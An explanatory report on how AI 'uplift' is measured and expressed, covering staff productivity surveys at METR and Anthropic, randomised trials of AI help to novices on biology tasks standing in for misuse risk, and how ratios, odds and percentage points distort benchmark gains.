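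| Average | Fifth person reports 20 | Fifth person reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.7 | 21.7 |
| Geometric mean | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |

If all five answers were accurate and everyone had produced the same amount before, the arithmetic mean would be the right average, since it gives the rise in the group's total output. But it depends mostly on the largest answer, which is often the least credible. The geometric mean makes more sense if people's errors are multiplicative, so that they are as likely to report double the true ratio as half of it. The median hardly depends on extreme answers, but it would also miss a real, very large gain by one person.

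Averaging staff estimates does not correct the result if everyone overestimates. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR doubts that staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, given how wrong the developers in its first trial were. It also criticises the Opus 4.6 survey for its small size and its framing. Staff read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. This may have encouraged lower answers, so the errors could go in either direction.

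### Three times the speed, but up to twice the value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, such as how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

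METR had expected speed to exceed value, because people with AI take on quick tasks that are worth less. The figures resemble its extreme example, in which a ratio of 3 on new tasks corresponds to 2.24 in value. There is also some evidence of such tasks at Anthropic, where staff said in August 2025 that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been reporting uplift on new tasks, which would make their answers too high as estimates of value.

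But the value answers may also be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported a ratio of at least 10 on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The survey is better evidence that speed and value differ than of how large either is.

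### Eight times as much code

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it doesn't measure what the output is worth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that the eightfold figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it may not describe the median engineer.

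Kwa asks how much more research such an increase implies. In the simplest version of the model, researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and AI helps only with code. Research output is the square root of the product of code output and other output, as in METR's example with documents and pull requests. Eight times as much code therefore makes research output √8, or about 2.83, times as large.

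The square root assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code, but Kwa finds that the result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend less time coding. AI must then have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and it would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup would explain the same amount of code. The result falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code.

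All of this assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more code per task when they could use AI (1.22 to 2.57 times as much, 95% interval). Kwa's rough central estimate of this ratio is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and research uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write code that contributes little, such as code to diagram all the dependencies in a project, or write code because doing so with AI is fun. Despite these problems, Kwa's central estimate of research uplift is still about 2.5.

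Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who also worked on METR's first trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. The model helps explain how code output relates to research output, but determining whether the uplift is above 2 requires better evidence of how valuable the extra code is.

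### How much uplift would double the pace of AI progress?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that even a fourfold uplift among staff did not meet this threshold. In a passage that Kwa quotes, it described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

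Its main reason was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to being able to replace its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. It also argued that making staff more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, which is another form of Amdahl's law. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers don't get more of it. Anthropic estimates that the fourfold uplift less than doubles the pace of overall progress, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold.

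Anthropic's index of scores on many benchmarks rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the later period starts. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributes the acceleration to advances by human researchers, but it hasn't published the details. Whether a threshold stated as a multiple of the pace of progress has been met therefore depends on the choice of baseline period and on how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

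*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises the fourfold figure because Anthropic didn't publish the question it asked. Redwood lists several possible meanings. One is that the staff's current work would take four times as long without AI, which is METR's uplift on new tasks. A much stronger claim is that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration and guesses, with low confidence, that it is only about 1.55 for Anthropic.

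Redwood also doubts that doubling progress would take an uplift of 40. Its rough model has two steps:

research speed = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

The one-third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With no extra computing power, an acceleration of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress takes an acceleration of about 5.3. Kwa gets a lower threshold by using the same exponent but leaving out the step from research speed to overall progress.

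| Source | Uplift needed | What it would double |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | AI research and development |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | Overall AI progress |
| AI Futures Project model, as Redwood understands it | 8 | Overall AI progress |
| Anthropic | About 40 | Overall AI progress |

Anthropic's figure may be so much higher because its survey measured something looser than serial labour acceleration. If the survey mostly captured uplift on new tasks, an answer of 40 could correspond to a much smaller acceleration. Anthropic hasn't published its model, so outsiders can't tell.

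The conclusion that progress had not doubled is easier to defend than the figure of 40. Under Redwood's formula, overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast with Redwood's uplift guess of 1.55, 1.4 times with Kwa's 2.5 and just under 1.8 times with the staff's 4. All are below 2, but these results depend on the exponent. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a true acceleration of 4 would make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

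Anthropic has since released stronger models. In a system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still well below the company's engineers at AI research and that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low for Mythos 5.1.

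## How much did AI help people in trials of biological-misuse risk?

AI companies and governments also measure uplift because they worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be unethical, so researchers compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet on substitute tasks, such as harmless laboratory work, exam questions and written plans. Reported results range from no measurable benefit to "4.16×". The trials differ in their tasks and models, and also in how well people did without AI, which has a large effect on any ratio.

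### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for parts of advanced virology, with no teaching on how to do them. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

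The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%) and five without AI did (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the success rate to a 162% rise. If two more people with AI had completed the sequence, the ratio would have been 1.18.

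Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Biology experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. In both cases, AI would slightly more than double the success rate, but the planned gain was 21.6 percentage points and the forecast gain was 15. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. From a baseline of 6.6%, tripling the odds would mean that 17.4% of the AI group finished.

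After seeing these results, they fitted a model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 86%. Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.

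The 0.79 is for finishing the whole core sequence and the 1.42 is for a single task, so they don't contradict each other. The ratios for the sequence's three tasks were 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54. Their product, 1.62, would be a valid ratio for the sequence only if success on each task were independent of success on the others. In this trial it wasn't, because people had to pass one of the tasks before they could try another, and some were better at laboratory work. The pooled estimate uses far more of the data than the count of nine finishers, so a modest benefit on individual tasks is the most likely interpretation. But the model was post hoc, and its interval is also consistent with no benefit.

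Hong and colleagues conclude that effects above about 2.6-fold are unlikely. That is less reassuring when the baseline success rate is higher. A 2.6-fold increase would raise a 6.6% success rate to 17%, and a 20% success rate to 52%.

### One result on five scales

The clearest sign of a benefit came from cell culture, the task of keeping living cells growing. With AI, 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without it (55.3%). The intervals for failures and odds in this table come from the usual large-sample formulas, and the other intervals come from Hong and colleagues.

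| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 13.6 points more successes | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Risk ratio, successes | 1.25, or 25% more | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Risk ratio, failures | 0.70, or 30% fewer | 0.46 to 1.06 |
| Odds ratio | 1.79, or 79% higher odds | 0.92 to 3.46 |
| Average time to success | 6.0 days sooner | 1.0 to 11.1 |

(Subtracting the rounded percentages gives 13.5 points instead of 13.6.)

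A headline reporting 79% higher odds would probably alarm more readers than one reporting 25% more successes, though both describe roughly ten extra successes in a group of 76. A reader who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would conclude that 99% of the AI group succeeded, when 69% did. The two success rates are more useful for judging misuse risk than any summary of them, because they show that most novices could already do this task without AI.

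Hong and colleagues calculated the six-day difference by averaging the time to success over the 53 days of the study, counting everyone who never succeeded as having taken all 53. The difference therefore reflects both how many people succeeded and how fast. The averages were 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without. Comparing medians makes the benefit look much larger. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45, a gap of 14 days.

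Only the interval for time excludes zero effect. Time measurements give more information than pass or fail results, so they can reveal a benefit that the success rates leave uncertain. But time was one of several exploratory outcomes, and with enough outcomes, one is likely to look impressive by chance.

### Why a ratio grows as the baseline shrinks

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The task AI helped with most depends on the effect-size scale. The success rates here are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

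| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference, points | Ratio of successes | Change in failures | Highest possible ratio of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 | 1.05 | −19% | 1.3 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 | −30% | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 | +3% | 5.4 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 1.54 | −7% | 8.4 |
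| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 1.58 | −4% | 15.2 |

Among the four tasks where the AI group did better, RNA measurement has the largest ratio of successes but the smallest gain in percentage points and the smallest fall in failures. Cell culture ranks first on both the gain and the fall, but third on the ratio. Hong and colleagues named the difference in success rates as their main measure before they analysed the data, but their main chart shows ratios. That chart makes RNA measurement look like the greatest success for AI, although its ratio is based on eight successes in the AI group and five in the other group.

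The reason is simple arithmetic:

risk ratio = 1 + difference / baseline

A gain of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 if the baseline is 50%, 2 if it is 10%, and 11 if it is 1%. As in the Swedish screening trial, the ratio also cannot exceed one divided by the baseline. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded at pipetting, the ratio would have been only 1.29.

The ratio of failures shows the opposite pattern. When 99% of people fail without AI, a gain of 10 percentage points in the success rate cuts failures by only about a tenth. When 20% fail, the same gain cuts failures in half. AI therefore tends to look most helpful on hard tasks when measured by the ratio of successes, and on easy tasks when measured by the ratio of failures.

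### "4.16× more accurate"

A computer-based study published in the same month reported a far more dramatic result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did longer programming or problem-solving tasks under just one of those conditions. According to the study's summary, novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

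That multiple comes from low scores. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4. The 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues label its interval an "odds-ratio confidence interval" in the results section, and multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises a 5% success rate to 18%, close to the reported figure. Multiplying the success rate itself would raise it to 21%. The summary's wording therefore overstates the ratio of success rates by about a fifth, while "4.16 times the odds of a correct answer" would have been accurate.

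The individual benchmarks show the same conflict between scales as the laboratory tasks.

| Benchmark | Without AI | With AI | Difference, points | Ratio | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 | −24% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 | −34% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the gap was "even larger" on the pathogen test, and call it the most extreme case because the score increased about fourfold. The gap on the pathogen test was larger in points, but uplift was greater on the virology test when measured as a ratio, which is the scale they quote.

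The marking method also affects the ratio. Several of the benchmarks required people to pick out every correct statement from a list, which is hard to do by luck. Giving credit for partly correct answers would probably raise both groups' scores and lower the ratio, even if people knew no more or less than before. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the AI group did better on that measure too.

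The choice of scale does not explain the contrast with the laboratory trial, however. Without AI, about 5% of the answers were right in the computer-based study and 6.6% of people finished the core sequence in the laboratory, so the largest possible ratios are similar (20 and 15). AI added about 12 percentage points in the computer-based study, whereas the difference in the laboratory was −1.4 points, with an interval that ends at +6.9. One likely reason is that the AI models could answer many of the questions without help. On most benchmarks they scored higher than the novices using them, so a novice could do well by passing on the model's answer, but people in the laboratory had to do the physical work themselves.

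### Written plans and rubric scores

Anthropic's own trials have mostly tested planning. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how the company gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence specialists graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The groups were small, with 8 to 10 people each according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

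*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of trials of biological-misuse risk as ratios of the average score with AI to the average score without it.

| Model | Planning trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Planning trial for Claude 4 | Virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 1.7 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | | 2.5 | 1.82 |
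| Claude Opus 4.5 | | | 1.97 |

The ratios for Opus 4.5 (1.97) and Opus 4 (2.5) aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks, and the virology trial used PhD-level participants, who could do more without AI. In the virology trial, which tested both models, Opus 4.5 had the higher ratio. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.5 between the two planning trials, which is unsurprising with groups of this size.

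For Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the reported average scores among PhD-level biologists were again compared with and without AI. They were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, a ratio of 1.73 and a gain of 27 points out of 100. *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the model's system card, gives the control score as 0.27 instead. If 0.27 were right, the ratio would be 2.37 and the gain 37 points, so the ratio is only as reliable as the control score.

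A ratio of rubric scores also depends on the rubric's arbitrary zero. The control score was 25%, so Opus 4's ratio of 2.5 implies a score of about 63% with the model. Suppose that 10 of the 100 marks were for trivial steps that everyone got right. Leaving those marks out would change the scores to 15 and 53 and raise the ratio from 2.5 to 3.5, though the plans would be the same and the gap would still be 38 marks.

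Earlier studies found smaller effects. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 tested 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students, and reported its results as points on a ten-point scale. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues summarise the whole study as a single ratio of 1.15, which hides the difference between the two groups. They give a ratio of 0.94, also not significant, for a RAND study in which 15 teams planned attacks. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested were much weaker than today's. Anthropic now treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Its newer trials test whether AI can replace scarce experts.

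Comparing results across studies shows how much the ratio owes to the baseline. For the rubric scores in this table, "failures" means marks lost.

| Result | Without AI | With AI | Difference, points | Ratio | Change in failures | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all benchmarks | 5% | 17% | 12 | 3.4 | −13% | 20 |
| Plans with Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.5 | −50% | 4 |
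| Virology with Mythos Preview | 37% | 64% | 27 | 1.7 | −43% | 2.7 |
| Active Site, cell culture | 55% | 69% | 14 | 1.25 | −30% | 1.8 |

The study by Zhang and colleagues ranks first by the ratio but last by both the difference and the change in failures. The four ratios are in the same order as their ceilings, so a reader could have guessed the ranking by ratio from the control groups' results alone.

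### Five times as a danger threshold

Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless want the main measure of harmful uplift to be the ratio U, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. They argue that people without technical training can understand it easily, since a U of 5 means AI multiplies performance by five. U also has no units, so they believe it allows comparisons between studies that measure accuracy, speed or quality. Regulators could require a review when U passes a set value.

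Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to be large enough to detect dangerous effects. Behavioural researchers usually consider a false alarm worse than a missed effect, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the reverse is true for a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe. They therefore recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example a U of 5, and recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it.

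Anthropic used this threshold in the Claude 4 planning trial, judging that a fivefold total uplift would mean "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the control group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic didn't publish their range. If 100% was the maximum, a model that made every novice's plan perfect would have had a U of 4 and stayed below the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards even though its ratio was only 2.5, because the company could no longer rule out a serious risk.

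The same problem affects any task that more than 20% of people can do without AI. On Active Site's cell-culture task, U cannot exceed 1.8. On the core sequence, a U of 5 would require raising the success rate from 6.6% to 33%. Writing for METR, one of the trial's authors gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. A 15-point gain from 6.6% would give a U of only 3.3.

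Planning a trial around a fixed ratio also leads to strange sample sizes. For a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, the standard formula requires nearly 5,000 people per group if the baseline is 0.1%, and about 53 if it is 6.6%. If the baseline is 20%, a fivefold increase means that everyone succeeds, and the formula requires only about four people per group, though it is crude for such small numbers. A trial that small would almost certainly miss a doubling from 20% to 40%. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly prioritize not missing dangerous effects like this, but a target in percentage points, or a target ratio chosen for the expected baseline, would serve that aim better.

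### An infinite ratio as a warning

If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This is reasonable, because enabling people to do something they could never have done differs in an important way from helping them do something faster.

It's hard to tell from a trial when that has happened, though. If none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be above 10%. Suppose that 2% of people would succeed with or without AI, and that a trial has 20 people in each group. There is a 67% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds and a 33% chance that at least one person in the AI group does. So there is a 22% chance of raising the flag even though AI makes no difference.

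The flag is also the same for 1 success in 20 as for 20 in 20, since both are infinitely more than none. If nobody succeeds in either group, it gives no result, because U would be zero divided by zero. This happened on one of the programming tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

### From uplift to harm

The ratio's most important weakness as a safety threshold is that harm depends on how many more people succeed. If everyone who tries has the same chance of success, then:

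expected extra successes = number of attempts × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

Suppose 1,000 people attempt something dangerous. If AI raises their success rate fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, that is an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or four more successes. If AI doubles a success rate of 20%, that is an increase of 20 percentage points, or 200 more successes. A threshold of a fivefold increase would flag the first case but miss the second, even though the second adds far more successes.

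The fivefold increase could still be harmful. Four extra successes would be a catastrophe if each one could start a pandemic, and the expected harm from that group would be five times as high as before. Judging the harm requires knowing how many people would try and how much damage each success would do, as well as the two success rates. AI might also persuade more people to try, which would add to the harm even if each person's chance of success stayed the same. A randomised trial that assigns everyone the same task can't measure whether AI leads more people to try.

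### If nobody knows the real baseline

The best argument for using the ratio is that the difference measured in a trial isn't the real-world difference either. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and separated the work into tasks. Hong and colleagues stress that this left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. A malicious novice's chance of success might be far below 6.6%, and nobody has measured it. If AI multiplied everyone's chances by the same factor, a trial could estimate that factor under easy conditions and an expert could apply it to a separate estimate of the real risk. A gain in percentage points doesn't transfer in this way, because a gain of 13.6 points makes no sense as a forecast if the real baseline is one in a million.

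How well novices would perform in the laboratory was a major point of disagreement before the Active Site trial, according to METR's author. When Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024, everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. By contrast, Active Site's designers expected nearly three times as many people to finish the core sequence without AI as actually did.

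The reply assumes that the ratio stays the same as the baseline changes. A ratio of success rates can't stay the same across the whole range, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. An odds ratio has no ceiling, so it could stay constant. This table shows the results of applying the odds ratio of 1.79 from the cell-culture task to other baselines.

| Without AI | With AI | Difference, points | Ratio of successes | Change in failures |
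|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.08 | 1.79 | −0.1% |
| 6.6% | 11.2% | 4.6 | 1.70 | −5% |
| 20% | 30.9% | 10.9 | 1.54 | −14% |
| 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 | 1.25 | −30% |
| 90% | 94.1% | 4.1 | 1.05 | −41% |

If the odds ratio were constant, applying the laboratory risk ratio of 1.25 to a baseline of 0.1% would understate the proportional increase in risk, because the correct ratio would be 1.79. Applying the laboratory difference of 13.6 percentage points would overstate the absolute increase by a factor of more than 100.

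No trial has shown that any of these measures stays constant between a student in a stocked laboratory and a determined attacker. AI might remove an obstacle that matters only to beginners, or it might help most with a step that the trial left out. Not knowing attackers' baseline success rate is a good reason not to read a trial's gain in percentage points as a forecast of real attacks. It is a weaker reason to put a ratio into a safety rule, because the rule would apply that ratio to the trial's own baseline. If trials published the success rates of both groups, experts could try several assumptions about the real baseline.

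### The case for many outcome measures

Researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that any single number can show how much AI helps. Their paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), describes a pilot trial with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet for a common three-day procedure, and the other five used both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone could attempt the procedure twice, and staff helped people who got stuck.

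| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference, points | Ratio of successes | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 | 3.0 | −50% |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 | 1.33 | −50% |
| A test confirmed the final product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 | 1.5 | −33% |

Depending on which outcome is counted, AI tripled the number of successes or raised it by a third. Allowing a second attempt more than halves the ratio of successes with AI to successes without it, but leaves the proportional fall in failures unchanged. Anyone assessing the threat would have to decide whether an attacker gets only one try, which depends on the attacker rather than on statistics. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly argue that the outcome measure should follow from an explicit description of the attacker and their goals. An attacker who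 needs only a small amount of a product calls for a different measure from one who needs a high yield.

They therefore recommend dividing a procedure into segments and letting everyone attempt every segment, even after failing an earlier one. Researchers would record success, the number and type of mistakes, and how people used the AI. In the pilot, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press red buttons that didn't exist. A success rate would not have revealed that problem, which a developer or safety team would want to know about.

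Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise choosing tasks that few or no people can finish without AI, because an easy task leaves no room for uplift to appear. This helps detect a benefit, but it also pushes the ratio towards infinity, so trials that follow this advice shouldn't report their results as a ratio alone. A task can also be too hard. In the Active Site trial, hardly anyone finished the core sequence with or without AI, which left very little to compare.

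Their further claim that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies is too strong. If AI had made no difference in the pilot, chance alone would have produced at least as large a first-attempt gap in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Without that calculation, a reader could easily take a threefold ratio from ten people as strong evidence.

The Active Site trial recorded many outcomes and still tested a main one. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, at 21 of them, more people in the AI group had got that far. This fits with their pooled estimate of a modest benefit and could not have been learned from the 5.2% and 6.6% alone. The 21 results are not independent, however, because the same people appear at every step, and anyone who got further in a task had also passed its earlier steps.

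## How large is a gain in a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that an AI model attempts without human help. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right, so a gain can be expressed in all the same ways as a gain in a trial's success rate.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The score dropped by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, while the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

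The previous model scored 33%. Moonshot gave up 17% of the improvement over that model if the improvement is measured in percentage points, 27% if it is measured in log-odds, and 35% if it is measured in the logarithm of the failure rate.

For misuse, the doubling of failures probably overstates the protection, because attackers can try again. If each attempt fails independently 19% of the time, two attempts in a row both fail only 3.6% of the time. Retrying helps less if the model always fails the same tasks. In that case, the 9.5-point difference is the better measure, because it is the share of tasks that attackers can no longer get the model to complete.

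A gain from a low starting score can look especially large as a ratio. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a test of hard questions from many disciplines, on which the best model at first scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. But Fable could use tools and the early models couldn't, so the gain reflects tool use as well as a better model. *Humanity's Last Exam* also excluded questions that leading models could already answer, which lowered the first score and so raised any ratio based on it.

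| Change in score | Points | Relative change | Change in failures | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, attack material removed: 90.5% to 81% | −9.5 | −10% | +100% | −0.80 |
| Kimi, compared with its predecessor: 33% to 81% | +48 | +145% | −72% | +2.16 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: 8% to 74.2% | +66.2 | +828% | −72% | +3.50 |
| Invented example: 90% to 99% | +9 | +10% | −90% | +2.40 |
| Invented example: 99% to 99.9% | +0.9 | +0.9% | −90% | +2.31 |

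The relative gain on Humanity's Last Exam is almost six times Kimi's gain over its predecessor, yet failures fell by 72% in both cases.

Near the top of a benchmark, mistakes in the answer key distort the failure rate. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%. A gain from 97% to 98% then cuts recorded failures by a third but eliminates all the real failures.

### When errors matter more than points

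Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds 9 percentage points and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, but each step removes 90% of the remaining errors. If a company answers 1,000 unrelated questions a day and every wrong answer does the same harm, the first step prevents 90 errors a day and the second prevents 9, so percentage points are the right scale for that company.

They are the wrong scale for a long job in which every step has to succeed. If steps fail independently and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of finishing all n steps is the per-step success rate raised to the power n.

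| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the longest feasible job about ten times as long. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so they can complete longer jobs than the table implies.

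Errors also determine how long people should spend checking a model's work. Lijo models a worker who looks for a mistake that is present in a share q of drafts. Finding it takes κ minutes on average, and every extra κ minutes of checking divides the chance that it is still hidden by e. The worker should stop when another minute of checking costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent:

best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

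Here c is the number of minutes lost when a mistake slips through, and R is the number of minutes needed to repair one that the worker finds. If q is below q†, checking isn't worthwhile. Because checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, going from 90% to 99% accuracy should save as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%.

This equality holds only when a missed mistake wastes a lot of time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. The first improvement then saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. The second saves less than one minute, because at 99% accuracy the worker has almost stopped checking. For both to save 11.5 minutes, a missed mistake would have to waste about 83 hours or more.

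The model also implies that, as long as checking is worthwhile, the share of drafts with a missed mistake stays at q† however good the AI is, so a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked more when told that the error rate was higher, but it switched between checking everything and checking almost nothing, so the logarithmic rule remains unconfirmed.

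### Log-odds, Elo ratings and capability indices

Several scales avoid the crowding near 0% and 100% by using log-odds. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, gives each model an ability C and each question a difficulty D. In its simplest form:

ln(odds of a correct answer) = C − D

One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every question by e. Chess players' Elo ratings use the same equation with different units and with an opponent in place of the question:

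chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If we treat the questions in the hacking test as equally strong opponents, Kimi lost 140 Elo points when Moonshot removed the attack material.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks in this way. For each model and benchmark it assumes:

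expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The extra number a measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and values of a together from the available scores. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

Epoch's index has no true zero, so one model can't be "20% more capable" than another on it. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version and 150 on a later one because Epoch had changed the units. Even the differences between models depend on the assumed curve. On a logistic curve with *a* = 1, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% correspond to abilities of −1, 0 and 2 relative to the benchmark's difficulty. A curve with a different shape could fit the same scores but give different gaps between those abilities.

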